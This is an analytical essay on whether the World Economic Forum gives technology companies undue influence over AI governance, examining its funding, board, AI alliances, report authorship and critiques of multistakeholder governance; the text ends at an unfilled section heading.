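# Does the World Economic Forum Give Industry Too Much Influence over AI Governance?

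## What is the World Economic Forum, and what exactly is it accused of?

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a not-for-profit foundation based near Geneva, Switzerland. Klaus Schwab, a business professor, started it in 1971 as the European Management Forum to introduce European executives to American management practice, and it took its present name in 1987. It is best known for its meeting each January in the Alpine resort of Davos, where about 3,000 executives, politicians, academics and journalists talk for up to five days. According to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), it also has more than 1,000 staff, six offices and 11 centres, which run projects all year on subjects such as health, energy and cybersecurity.

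One of those centres brings companies and governments together to write guidance on using and regulating artificial intelligence (AI). A linked network of centres around the world tests technology policies with governments. Critics object that the companies with the most to lose from strict AI rules help to finance the Forum and shape its proposals. There are several versions of this complaint, and some could be true even if others are false.

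### Legal form and money

Under Swiss law, a foundation is a body of assets that a founder sets aside for a stated purpose, with a board to oversee it. It has no shareholders, and it doesn't have members in the way a trade union does. The Forum calls roughly 1,000 companies, typically with turnover above $5 billion, its members and partners. These companies pay to participate, but the trustees themselves choose new trustees. In 2015, for example, they elected three people, two of them company chief executives, according to eTurboNews' *World Economic Forum announces new board trustees*. In January of that year, the Swiss government had recognised the Forum as "the international institution for public-private cooperation", but this did not make it an intergovernmental body like the United Nations. No treaty created it, and no country has a vote in it.

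In the year to 30 June 2025, the Forum took in 468.5 million Swiss francs, of which 286.7 million, or 61%, came from partnership and membership, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025*. Participation fees added 39.6 million, and restricted funds, which are donations tied to a particular purpose, added 61.1 million. Four years earlier, in a pandemic year with no participation fees in the accounts, partnership and membership made up 76% of a much smaller total. Company fees have therefore grown in francs but shrunk as a share of income, though some of the other income may also come from companies.

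Spread over 1,000 companies, 286.7 million francs is an average of nearly 290,000 each. Fees vary widely because companies pay more to join more meetings, projects and initiatives. In 2011 a basic membership cost $52,000 a year and a "strategic partnership" $527,000, and the Forum raised its fees by a fifth in 2014. Those prices are old, but the link between payment and participation is directly relevant to the complaint. The accounts don't show how much of the money comes from AI companies, because they combine the fees of all partners and members, including software firms, banks and mining companies, in a single line.

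### The board and its leaders

A Board of Trustees oversees the Forum, and a Managing Board under the President and CEO runs it day to day. The World Economic Forum's annual report of September 2026 lists 28 trustees, including the two co-chairs. Fifteen are listed only with a company post. Al Gore is listed both as a former US vice-president and as chairman of an investment firm. Eight others come from public life, including the heads of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. The remaining four are a cellist, a physicist, a retired professor and a member of a Chinese research centre's advisory committee. The list still includes Thomas Buberl, chief executive of the insurer Axa, although Swissinfo's *Axa CEO Thomas Buberl leaves WEF board* (2026) reported in late August that he had left.

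People from business therefore hold more than half the seats, and no leader of a trade union, consumer group or digital-rights group holds any. Business's share is even larger on the smaller committees. In 2025 all four members of the Audit and Risk Committee held company posts, as did four of the six members of the Governing Board, an inner group of trustees. Another Governing Board member had once run Nestlé.

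This is limited evidence about AI companies in particular, because no executive of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft is a trustee. The closest to an AI firm on the list is probably Salesforce, the business-software company that Marc Benioff runs. The Forum's formal answer, on its *Leadership and Governance* page, is that trustees come from business, politics, academia and civil society, and do not represent personal or professional interests in their board work. The trustees' job titles cannot show whether they follow this rule.

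The Forum's leadership has changed several times since Schwab, its founder, began to withdraw. The World Economic Forum's *Institutional update* (2024) set out a plan to hand Schwab's executive power to the President and the Managing Board by January 2025. Schwab gave up the chair in April 2025, and the trustees appointed the vice-chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, as interim chair (World Economic Forum, 2025). Brabeck-Letmathe resigned in August, and three days later the board elected two co-chairs: Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chair of the drug company Roche. The President, Børge Brende, stepped down in February 2026. Alois Zwinggi took over, at first on an interim basis, according to the World Economic Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026). By September the Forum was describing Zwinggi simply as President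 and CEO.

Fink, Hoffmann and Zwinggi are still in post in December 2026, but the chair will soon change. On 4 December the trustees voted unanimously to offer it to Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank, who will start in the second half of March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). A person from public office will then replace two from large companies. The majority on the board will stay the same but may come to matter more, since the Swiss business magazine Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026) reports that Hoffmann wants to strengthen the board now that the founder has gone.

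Lagarde's election also exposes a weakness in how the board enforces its own rules. The Forum limits trustees to three terms of three years, but Lagarde joined the board's predecessor in 2008, and five other trustees have also served for ten years or more, according to Bilanz's *Amtsdauer einiger Stiftungsräte des WEF widerspricht Regeln* (2026). No one outside the board, including the companies that pay the Forum, can vote trustees out over such breaches.

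### What the Forum can and cannot do

The Forum cannot pass laws, fine companies, inspect AI models or require governments to follow its recommendations. Its AI centre holds meetings, runs pilots and produces soft law. A pilot tests a draft policy or technology with a government or company, and others are meant to copy it if it works. Soft law means principles, toolkits and certification schemes that guide conduct without legal force.

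The AI projects listed in the World Economic Forum's annual report fit that description. Under its main AI membership body, the AI Global Alliance, the Forum runs a project that develops "practical frameworks" for AI governance and regulation, a community for chief AI officers, and a platform that publicises successful uses of AI. Separately, it convenes regulators, policy-makers and industry leaders to discuss "agile" ways of governing new technologies. Regulation is only part of the list, much of which concerns getting companies and governments to adopt AI.

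A body without legal power can still have influence, and Desmond McNeill has described how the Forum comes by its own. McNeill distinguished three routes:

- Convening power: the Forum can put the heads of large companies in a room with heads of government and of international organisations, most visibly at Davos.
- Shaping ideas: it works as a think tank, whose reports and vocabulary find their way into other people's policies.
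- Public-private partnerships: it helps to set up, and takes part in, ventures in which companies and public bodies act together.

McNeill was studying global health, and the main example of a partnership was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a vaccine-funding body that the Forum co-founded. Applying the scheme to AI is therefore an argument by analogy. The analogy seems fair for the activities themselves, because the Forum also holds meetings, publishes frameworks and runs pilots in AI. But McNeill's work cannot show whether these activities have as much effect in AI as in health. Vaccine development depends on public money and a handful of international bodies, while AI development mostly does not.

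### From a draft policy to a law

The Forum comes closest to actual rule-making through partnership, and it has built a network for this. The first Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) began work in San Francisco in 2017. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is Schwab's phrase for the current wave of new technologies, including AI. The network, now called the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network, has 24 centres in 18 countries, according to the Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026).

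Each centre is an independent member of the network with a local host, which may be a ministry, a university or a foundation. Rwanda's centre, for instance, belongs to the country's technology ministry, and the minister, Paula Ingabire, is also a trustee of the Forum. Each centre also has partners. The centre in the United Arab Emirates works partly on AI policy, and its partners include government departments, the Dubai police, an airline and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. The partner list does not give anyone's role, so it shows that G42 takes part but not what G42 has asked for.

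In outline, a centre gathers officials, companies and academics to draft a policy for a new technology. A government or company then tests the draft, and the partners revise it based on the results. If it works, the government makes it permanent, and the Forum presents it to other countries as a model.

Serbia provides a well-documented example, although it doesn't involve AI. Until recently, Serbian employees with a long illness had to carry papers between their doctor, their employer and the state health insurance fund. The country's C4IR centre, which the government's IT office hosts, led the work to replace the paper with an electronic system. It defined the problem, designed the policy, and then coordinated work on a new law, its detailed regulations and the software at the same time. More than 500 people and organisations took part in public discussions of the law, and over 3,000 people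 attended information days before the system became compulsory. The World Economic Forum estimates the saving for employers at $7.5 million to $18 million a year, and expects the project to serve as a model for digitising other public services in Serbia.

The Forum makes no laws, but a centre in its network managed the work that led to the statute Serbia's legislature enacted. There is no sign of anything sinister. The centre sits inside the government, the Forum says the consultation was broad, and sick people no longer have to act as couriers. But the example shows that a Forum project can lead quite directly to a binding rule, and the same would be true of a project in which technology companies had far more at stake.

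The network is also moving further into AI. Three of the five centres that joined in January 2026, in London, Paris and Abu Dhabi, focus on it. Their stated aims, which usually include the word "responsible", are mostly to speed up AI adoption and make their regions more competitive. Companies that sell AI want the same things, but so do many governments, so it is hard to tell from the centres' mission statements whether the companies persuaded the governments or the other way round.

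### Three claims inside one complaint

Much of the argument about the Forum concerns two forms of governance, multilateral and multistakeholder. Multilateral governance is rule-making by governments, through treaties and bodies such as the United Nations. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, governments agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty bound each country that ratified it. In multistakeholder governance, companies, governments, civil society groups and experts share the decisions. The internet's domain name system is governed this way through ICANN, an organisation in which businesses, engineers, governments and ordinary users all have a recognised role. The Forum promotes the multistakeholder approach, and some of its critics want the multilateral one defended against it.

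Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator consistently adopts policies that favour the firms it regulates. A textbook case is the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which for decades protected established trucking companies by keeping new competitors out and freight rates high. One decision that pleases an industry does not amount to capture, since it may simply be a good decision. The Forum regulates nobody, so it cannot itself be captured in this sense. Anyone who describes its AI work as regulatory capture must mean that a government regulator came to favour AI companies and that the Forum helped bring this about.

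That is hard to prove, and many critics make a different claim. The complaint that the Forum gives industry too much influence over AI governance contains three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

One claim is that the Forum gives companies access to policy-makers and a role in drafting proposals that other groups lack. Documents such as fee scales, committee lists, the names of report authors and the partner lists of pilots can largely settle this, but it is essential to compare companies with other groups. A committee with ten companies on it is weaker evidence for the claim if it also has ten consumer groups, or if the companies could have reached the same ministers without the Forum.

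Another accusation is about legitimacy, that the people who take part in the Forum's work answer to no public for what they propose. McNeill's doubts about the Forum's accountability are of this kind. The relevant facts are who chose the participants, who can remove them and how much of the discussion is open to outsiders. Those facts alone will not settle the dispute, because people disagree about how much accountability is needed from a body that only gives advice. Good results will not settle it either, because someone who thinks that only elected governments should design AI rules will object to a strict and sensible rule from the Forum as much as to a lax one.

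The claim about outcomes is that AI rules end up more favourable to industry than they would have been without the Forum. To support this, a critic has to trace a particular proposal from a Forum document into a government's policy, show that it helped companies, and give some reason to think the government would otherwise have chosen differently. The last step is the hardest. Suppose a government takes part in a Forum pilot and afterwards drops a plan for compulsory audits of AI systems. The pilot may have caused the change, but technology companies also lobby governments directly, and governments that want investment have their own reasons to regulate them lightly.

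## Who sits in the Forum's AI alliances and writes their reports?

The claim about access is the easiest of the three to check, because the Forum names many of the people who take part in its AI work. Since 2019 it has set up three bodies for that work. Technology companies have had leading roles in all of them, but the other groups taking part have changed a good deal.

### From the AI Council to the AI Governance Alliance

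The Global AI Council came first. Pandaily's *World Economic Forum Establishes “A.I. Council”* (2019) reported its creation at that January's Davos meeting and listed executives from Tencent, Salesforce and the consultancy Accenture among its members. VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global AI council to address governance gaps* identified its co-chairs as Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google in China. Other members included IBM, the engineers' association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology), and ministers from Britain, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates.

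The council was one of six that the Forum created to help policy-makers regulate new technologies, according to CADE's *The World Economic Forum creates six technology policy councils*. So the president of a company that would have to obey any new AI rules was jointly in charge of advising policy-makers on them.

The Global AI Action Alliance, which the Forum launched in January 2021 with more than 100 organisations, had broader leadership. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, co-chaired it with Vilas Dhar, the head of a charitable foundation. The steering committee included the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries; UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture; and Sharan Burrow, then leader of the International Trade Union Confederation. Dhar's foundation funded the alliance with a $500,000 grant, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global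 alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*. In *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*, Cheney (2021) reported that Dhar wanted wider participation because AI technologies were "in too few hands to shape our common future".

IBM still benefited considerably from the alliance. The company offered participants its AI ethics methods and "consulting expertise", according to IBM's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021). A year earlier, it had used Davos to call for "precision regulation" of AI. Cheney reported that at the launch Krishna argued that governments should regulate lightly where risks are small and more heavily where they are large, and said the alliance would help them make such decisions. This position is respectable, and the European Union's AI Act also sorts systems by risk. But IBM held it before the alliance existed, and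 as co-chair, Krishna was well placed to promote it.

The AI Governance Alliance followed in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum's (2023) launch statement included endorsements from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, but none from a government, university or civil society group. In January 2024 the alliance published three papers written with its knowledge partners, IBM Consulting and Accenture, which helped the Forum with research and writing, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance* describes the alliance as "led together with" the two firms. That may overstate their role, since the Forum runs the alliance, but it suggests that a member's own university saw their role as a large one.

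### The steering committee

Ten of the 15 members of the alliance's current steering committee come from companies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners*. Google has two seats, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, IBM, Salesforce, Qualcomm, the consultancy Bain and the education company DeepLearning.AI have one each. The other five members are three ministers, from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and two professors, from Oxford and Tsinghua. No member comes from a trade union, consumer group or other civil society organisation.

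Companies account for two-thirds of the members, the same share as in an early list in Emirates 24/7, which had six company representatives among its nine names but may be incomplete. The main change came between the 2021 alliance and the 2023 one, when the leadership no longer included the union leader, the OECD or UNESCO.

The Forum describes the committee's members as "organizations pioneering AI inventions". That would explain why no trade union is included, but Bain and three government ministries are members and fit the description no better than a union would. The committee advises on and reviews the alliance's output. IBM's vice-chairman, Gary Cohn, sits on the committee, and its consulting arm helped to write the 2024 papers, so the company has had a role in both writing and reviewing the alliance's work.

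Google and Microsoft could surely get a meeting with any of these ministers without the Forum's help, but the committee gives them a standing role in reviewing guidance addressed to governments. No union or consumer group has an equivalent role. The Forum doesn't say whether committee members can change or block a report, so it is hard to know how much influence the role gives them.

### Who wrote one report

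The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), a white paper for policy-makers and regulators on how to govern systems such as ChatGPT, is probably the best Forum text in which to look for company influence. Two of its three lead authors worked for Accenture and one for the Forum. The credits name nine Accenture employees in all, including the firm's chief corporate and government affairs officer and a government relations manager. Accenture sells AI services to companies and governments, so it has a stake in the rules.

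The report also thanks the members of a working group, who commented on the drafts. The foreword puts the group at over 110 people, but the list has 106 names. Sorting them by employer gives the following:

| Sector | Members | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 48 | 45% | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Visa, BP |
| Universities and research institutes | 21 | 20% | Columbia, Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute |
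| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 20 | 19% | European Commission, Canada, UNICEF |
| Civil society | 15 | 14% | Center for Democracy and Technology, WITNESS |
| The Forum's own network of centres | 2 | 2% | C4IR Rwanda |

A few of these classifications are debatable. For example, the industry row includes a law firm and India's software trade association, and the New York Academy of Sciences could be counted as research rather than civil society. Reclassifying such cases would change the totals by a handful and would not change the order of the largest sectors. Companies had more than twice as many members as any other sector and more than three times as many as civil society, but they were a minority of the group. Adding the nine from Accenture brings them to 57 out of 115, just under half.

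Of the 48 people from industry, 20 worked in policy, government relations or public affairs, and another eight were lawyers or worked on legal matters. Most of the industry members therefore did work that involves dealing with regulators or the law. Such people are a natural choice for a paper about regulation, but it means that these companies mostly contributed something other than engineering knowledge.

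There was no trade union or consumer organisation, but there was also nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The civil society members included Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the large AI companies, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety warns that AI could cause human extinction.

We would need the drafts and the comments on them to know who wrote which sentence or whose comments the authors accepted. A head count cannot show this, because one member may have rewritten a chapter while another skimmed a draft.

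Some of the report's advice suits technology companies, but other parts suggest that they did not dictate it. The report advises governments to examine their existing laws before making new ones for AI, and to identify where those laws might be "applied, adapted or foregone". Most technology companies would welcome that. But the report also treats control over computing power and data as a competition problem, calls for international prohibitions on some forms of generative AI, and warns regulators against copying the "move fast and break things" attitude of technology firms. On the use of copyrighted work to train AI, it gives the arguments of both creators and developers and asks governments to clarify the law.

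### From governance to adoption

The AI Governance Alliance is now called the AI Global Alliance, and both names abbreviate to AIGA. The World Economic Forum (2025) still used the old name in February of that year, so the change came later. The alliance's current pages give no date or reason for it, and the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* uses the new name when listing the June 2023 launch.

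The alliance's aims have changed along with its name. In 2023 its main goal was to produce practical recommendations for the responsible design, development and deployment of generative AI, and its three areas of work were safe systems, sustainable applications, and resilient governance and regulation. The Forum now says the alliance's job is to get AI adopted around the world, in forms that serve society's needs and are both accountable and transparent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page lists seven workstreams, only two of which are mainly about governance or technical safeguards. The other five cover the use of AI in industry, national competitiveness, "AI-first" companies, energy, and a programme called MINDS that publicises successful uses of AI. The technical workstream, now called "Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities", no longer has "safe" in its title, although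 its task still includes developing guardrails.

The alliance's publications follow the same pattern. Its timeline for 2025 and the first half of 2026 has 12 entries, counting one series as a single report. Only one has "governance" in its title, *AI Agents in Action: Foundations for Evaluation and Governance*, from November 2025. The seven titles from 2026 include *The AI-First Operating System*, *Organizational Transformation in the Age of AI* and *Proof over Promise*. The Forum again worked with Accenture on *Proof over Promise*, which drew on hundreds of examples of companies using AI, according to Manila Bulletin's *WEF* (2026). Titles are a crude measure, since a playbook for "trusted adoption" of AI agents may contain plenty of advice on controlling them, but these titles fairly clearly emphasize using AI over governing it.

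The alliance's focus on adoption predates its new name. The Forum launched MINDS in January 2025, when the alliance still had "governance" in its title, as Digitalisation World's *Advancing AI transformation* reported. The 2021 alliance already had the stated purpose of speeding up the adoption of "inclusive, trusted, and transparent AI". The strong emphasis on governance in 2023 looks more like the exception.

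A body that promotes its members' products is a poor candidate for drafting the rules on those products, and the alliance still has a workstream that brings regulators together to shape AI governance. But if more and more of its work is advising companies on how to use AI, less of it is an attempt to influence regulation, which weakens the charge against the Forum.

### Does any of this amount to capture?

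*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to describe how AI companies influence their regulators. The researchers identify 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials moving into industry jobs), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

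The paper never mentions the Forum or Davos, so anyone who uses it against the Forum is applying general categories to a case the researchers did not study.

The 249 instances are also limited as evidence. Birhane and colleagues took 25 of the articles from their own collection on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, so the results depend heavily on which articles are included. The researchers say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, or whether these mechanisms change regulation.

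Two members of the team read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. That procedure is reasonable, but the disagreements show that even the people who devised the categories found them hard to apply consistently. A critic who applies one of the labels to the Forum should therefore say exactly which facts justify it.

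The alliance resembles "standard setting in consortia", but the definition requires a consortium to set or dictate practices without other relevant stakeholders, and the 2024 working group included 20 people from public bodies and 15 from civil society. To justify the label, a critic would have to show that their presence was nominal, for instance because the authors ignored their comments, or that the missing unions and consumer groups were essential. The critic would also need an example of an alliance framework that became a standard other companies had to follow.

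"Ethics washing" means that companies pose as guardians of ethics or safety without doing much to back it up. Membership of an alliance for responsible AI could serve that purpose very well, but showing that it does would require evidence of a company's conduct, not just a membership list. For example, one of the January 2024 papers set out the Presidio AI Framework for managing risks over the whole life of an AI model. If a company on the steering committee promoted the framework in public and ignored it in its own products, that would be good evidence of ethics washing.

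A third label, "private meetings with regulators", covers contacts outside the channels that lobbying laws regulate. Ministers and executives sit on the same committee, but whether that counts depends on what they discuss there and on the disclosure rules in Rwanda, Singapore and the Emirates. A critic would need minutes or ministerial diaries to show that it does. For all three labels, public information about the alliance shows little more than an opportunity for the conduct described.

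### The Forum's reply

In 2025 the Forum called the alliance "one of the largest and most diverse networks of AI stakeholders globally". Published membership figures vary, and none has a clear date. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum*, which uses the alliance's old name, gives over 600 members from more than 460 organisations. The alliance's "about" page gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations, and its home page gives more than 1,200 individuals from over 600. The most likely explanation is that the alliance grew and the Forum didn't update every page. The World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* page gives "400+ public and private partners", but that figure covers all the projects of the Forum's AI centre and presumably isn't a count of the alliance's members.

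Even the largest figure is little evidence of balance, because the Forum does not break it down by sector. The 2024 working group is better evidence for the Forum's side, since it was quite diverse. But the people who write a draft or sit on the steering committee are less diverse than those who comment on the draft.

The other half of the reply is about expertise. Cathy Li, the head of the Forum's AI centre, argues that regulators are struggling to keep up with AI, so companies and governments should work on the problem together. This argument has considerable merit, because developers know things about their models that no ministry can find out alone, and a rule drafted without them may be unworkable. Dhar made a related point about the 2021 alliance, saying it was better to share decisions with technology companies than to try to corral them.

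But the need for expertise justifies some seats more easily than others. It is a good reason to have engineers explain how a model can fail, and the alliance's technical workstream includes chief science officers and AI producers. It is a weaker reason for a consultancy to supply two of three lead authors for a paper on regulation, or for policy staff and lawyers to fill most of industry's places in the working group. It also doesn't explain why a trade union leader sat on the steering committee in 2021 but none does today. Unions know a good deal about what happens when an employer brings AI into a workplace, which is now much of what the alliance writes about.

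## Why do critics call the Forum's model undemocratic, and how is it defended?

A trade union seat on the AI alliance's steering committee would widen access but wouldn't satisfy critics who object to any governing by invitation. Their complaint is about legitimacy. Political scientists distinguish output legitimacy, which comes from good results, from input legitimacy, which comes from the way people take part in decisions and hold the decision-makers to account. McNeill (2023), in *The World Economic Forum*, suggests that the Forum might claim output legitimacy, since it can be quite effective in achieving its aims, but is "surely weak" on input legitimacy. The Forum appears to lack accountability even to the companies that finance it.

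McNeill was writing about health, but the same board oversees the Forum's AI work, and the paying companies have no vote on who sits on it. This gives industry less control over the Forum than critics tend to suggest. But companies can stop paying, and a foundation that depends on their fees has good reason to keep them happy.

### The Global Redesign Initiative

Harris Gleckman has argued most fully that the Forum's model is undemocratic. Gleckman worked for the United Nations (UN) for many years, including at its Centre on Transnational Corporations and as head of the New York office of its trade and development body. Gleckman mainly criticises a 600-page report that the Forum published in 2010, after the financial crisis. The report came out of the Global Redesign Initiative, which *Multi-stakeholder Governance* (Gleckman, 2016) says Klaus Schwab and two other senior Forum leaders ran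 for 18 months. They set up 40 Global Agenda Councils, made up of executives, academics, officials, campaigners and others, to write proposals on particular subjects.

The report proposed redefining the international system so that intergovernmental laws and institutions would be a core part of it, but "not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial" one. When a new problem appeared, the companies, governments, civil society groups and parts of the UN that agreed on an approach would act together, without waiting for every country to consent. Governments could defer to such a group, recognise it informally or give its results legal force afterwards. Gleckman finds this both ingenious and disturbing, because the change can happen one group at a time and no intergovernmental body has to approve it.

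The report also called for stronger intergovernmental institutions, as Gleckman acknowledged in an earlier Carnegie Council article, *Multi-stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism* (2013). But Gleckman found few concrete proposals for strengthening them outside finance and the oceans, and none to enlarge the mandate or budget of any major UN body. The Forum seems to have wanted governments to keep their existing institutions while much of the new work was done outside them.

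Gleckman's criticism differs from the conspiracy theories about the Forum because anyone can read the report it draws on. Many of those theories concern the "Great Reset", the Forum's 2020 proposal for economic recovery after Covid-19, and some versions hold that a global elite planned the pandemic to seize control. *Constructing business authority in global governance* (Calmettes and Pfister, 2025) is highly critical of the Forum but also classes the stories about the Great Reset as far-right conspiracy theories. The Forum regularly has to deal with such stories. An interview with Paul Smyke, who ran its North American work, for the Washington Examiner's *Davos explains itself* (2023) covered whether the Forum wants to make people eat bugs. Gleckman's argument doesn't depend on a secret plan, and a reader can accept its facts while rejecting its conclusion.

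The Global Redesign Initiative predates the Forum's first AI council by nearly a decade, so critics who cite it against the AI alliance are applying a general argument. In *Multistakeholderism*, Gleckman (2023) begins to extend that argument to AI, which he lists with nanotechnology, gene splicing and drones as a field in which leading firms decide how to govern "their" sector with little state involvement. He asks governments to set up multilateral systems for these technologies instead. But the paper mentions AI only in passing and does not examine any of the Forum's AI projects.

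### Who chooses the stakeholders?

Each government appoints its own delegate in multilateral governance, but the founders of a multistakeholder group decide which kinds of people have a stake, which organisations represent each kind, and usually which individuals attend. A campaigner may then appear as the voice of "civil society" without a mandate from anyone or a duty to report back. According to Gleckman, founders tend to invite those who share their approach and leave out those the outcome is likely to harm. At the time, the Forum's secretariat picked the members of all its councils.

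Gleckman traces the problem to Schwab's original theory of management. A diagram in the Forum's own history book puts the company in the centre, surrounded by its owners, creditors, customers, suppliers and collaborators. The "national economy" gets its own oval, and "government and society" share one. Putting the company first makes sense in a theory about running a firm, but it is an odd starting point for governing anything else. The World Economic Forum's *Making sense of Davos* (2012) also puts the company at the centre when it explains the "multistakeholder" principle. It holds that members "can only truly understand their interests by encountering the interests of others". That is a decent reason for a company to want a trade unionist at Davos, but a weaker one for the trade unionist to come.

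One defense is that someone has to choose the members of a working group on generative AI, since a worldwide election is impossible, and that the UN hand-picks its advisers too. Calmettes and Pfister point out that Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, co-chaired the UN's High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation. But the UN Secretary-General, who convened that panel, is accountable to the General Assembly, which controls the UN's budget, while the Forum's president is accountable only to its trustees.

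The Forum also chooses which governments can attend. By its 2023 meeting it had banned the Russian government but not the Chinese Communist Party, which the Washington Examiner also raised with Smyke. Russia kept its seat at the UN, where member states do not need an invitation. Many people would approve of the Forum's ban on Russia, but a small country that annoys the Forum's partners has no such protection at the Forum either.

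### Equal seats and unequal power

Gleckman sees a problem even if the members are selected fairly. A multistakeholder group treats an ambassador, an executive and a professor as equals, although only the ambassador acts for a body with legal duties to a population. Large companies also have more power in practice, because they can afford to attend every meeting, have more technical staff, and can often carry out or obstruct whatever the group decides.

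Companies can also gain more seats by splitting into categories. In *The UN's stakeholder approach is dangerous for democracy*, an article for Democracy Without Borders, Gleckman describes business groups arguing for separate places in climate bodies for investment banks, pension consultants, retailers, accountants and others, with a single place for all of civil society. The same could easily happen in AI, where model developers, chip makers, cloud providers and consultancies have distinct interests and could each claim a seat.

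Defenders can reply that the intergovernmental alternative is not very democratic. In the UN General Assembly, a government that jails its opponents has the same vote as one that can lose an election. Five countries hold vetoes in the Security Council, and the International Monetary Fund gives richer countries more votes. Gleckman reports the claim that governments do not really represent the public, and answers that stakeholders are self-selected and hand-picked. This is true but doesn't answer the claim, because a hand-picked human rights lawyer may speak for people under a dictatorship better than their ambassador does. Gleckman also concedes that some governments resisting the stakeholder approach want to protect their own sovereignty or keep outsiders out of UN meetings.

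This defence is weak because the Forum invites the same governments. One of the three ministers on the AI alliance's steering committee comes from the United Arab Emirates, where voters do not choose the government. If the problem with multilateral governance is that undemocratic states take part, also including Google and Microsoft does not solve it.

### Who answers for a bad decision?

UN bodies have rules on voting, financial reports and the rights of small delegations, and three centuries of international law have defined states' obligations to one another. Multistakeholder groups have no common rules. Gleckman found no general standards for publishing their agendas, disclosing payments or declaring conflicts of interest, and the agendas of the Global Agenda Councils were not public. Members can also leave when they like, so a company can drop out of a scheme that is going badly while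 the governments in it remain accountable for the result.

Gleckman's example from outside technology is the Kimberley Process, which diamond companies, governments and campaigners set up to certify diamonds and keep those that finance wars off the market. The main civil society groups later withdrew because, in Gleckman's account, the companies and mining states did not properly apply their own labelling rules, which the campaigners had no means of enforcing.

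Defenders usually argue that participation is voluntary and governments still make the decisions. A minister who adopts a Forum framework is as responsible for it as for any other policy, whoever wrote the first draft. On this view, the government still provides the accountability that Gleckman finds lacking in the group. This defence works well where a legislature debates and passes a law, as Serbia's did with its electronic sick-leave system, but less well for soft law, on which no legislature votes.

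It also overlooks the power to define the problem. The campaign group Global Witness used the term "blood diamonds", which the Kimberley Process replaced with the more neutral "conflict diamonds". Gleckman argues that whoever frames an issue first can make a market-based solution look best. A government that makes the final decision may therefore be choosing among options that someone else selected.

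Calmettes and Pfister apply a similar argument to technology, including AI. They examine Schwab's idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and find three linked claims treated as certain: the new technologies will spread, they will disrupt the world, and governance must adapt by giving technology leaders a central role. If these claims are certain, there is little point in asking whether stronger regulation could reduce the disruption, or whether the companies that own the technology are steering its spread. The researchers note that the UN, the World Trade Organization and the BRICS group of large emerging economies have used Schwab's phrase.

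This is good evidence that the Forum's vocabulary spreads, but much weaker evidence that governments decide differently as a result, because officials attach fashionable phrases to all sorts of policies. While this phrase was spreading, the European Union wrote its AI Act, which imposes binding duties on AI companies.

### Why developing countries might lose

Gleckman's 2023 paper was published jointly by the Transnational Institute, a network of activist scholars in Amsterdam, and the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Its central point is that developing countries benefit from a rule of one country, one vote because they form a large majority of the UN's members, but they lose that advantage in a group whose founders choose the members.

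Gleckman thinks money makes this worse. Rich governments have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and most miss it. If they can present companies as the source of trillions for development, they have an excuse to go on missing it. Companies prefer goals that offer a commercial return. His example is Sustainable Energy for All, a multistakeholder body that he says dropped the word "affordable" from the UN's 2015 goal of "affordable, reliable, sustainable, and modern energy". But the UN launched that body in 2011, before governments adopted the goal, so at least the order of events is wrong.

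The paper's figures on participation also support its case less than they appear to. It counts seven developing countries among the 32 members of the steering committee of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in the world's banks and markets. That share is poor, but the board consists of finance ministries, central banks and other public authorities, so the imbalance comes from rich governments leaving out poorer ones, not from multistakeholderism. Much intergovernmental work on AI has the same fault because it takes place in clubs such as the G7.

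By this measure the Forum's AI alliance does rather well. The three countries with ministers on its steering committee, Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, although two of them are now rich. Gleckman could answer that the rest of the bloc did not choose them and cannot replace them. That is a fair objection to calling them representatives, but it doesn't show that poorer countries would have more say in the clubs that currently discuss AI without them.

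### The 2019 partnership with the United Nations

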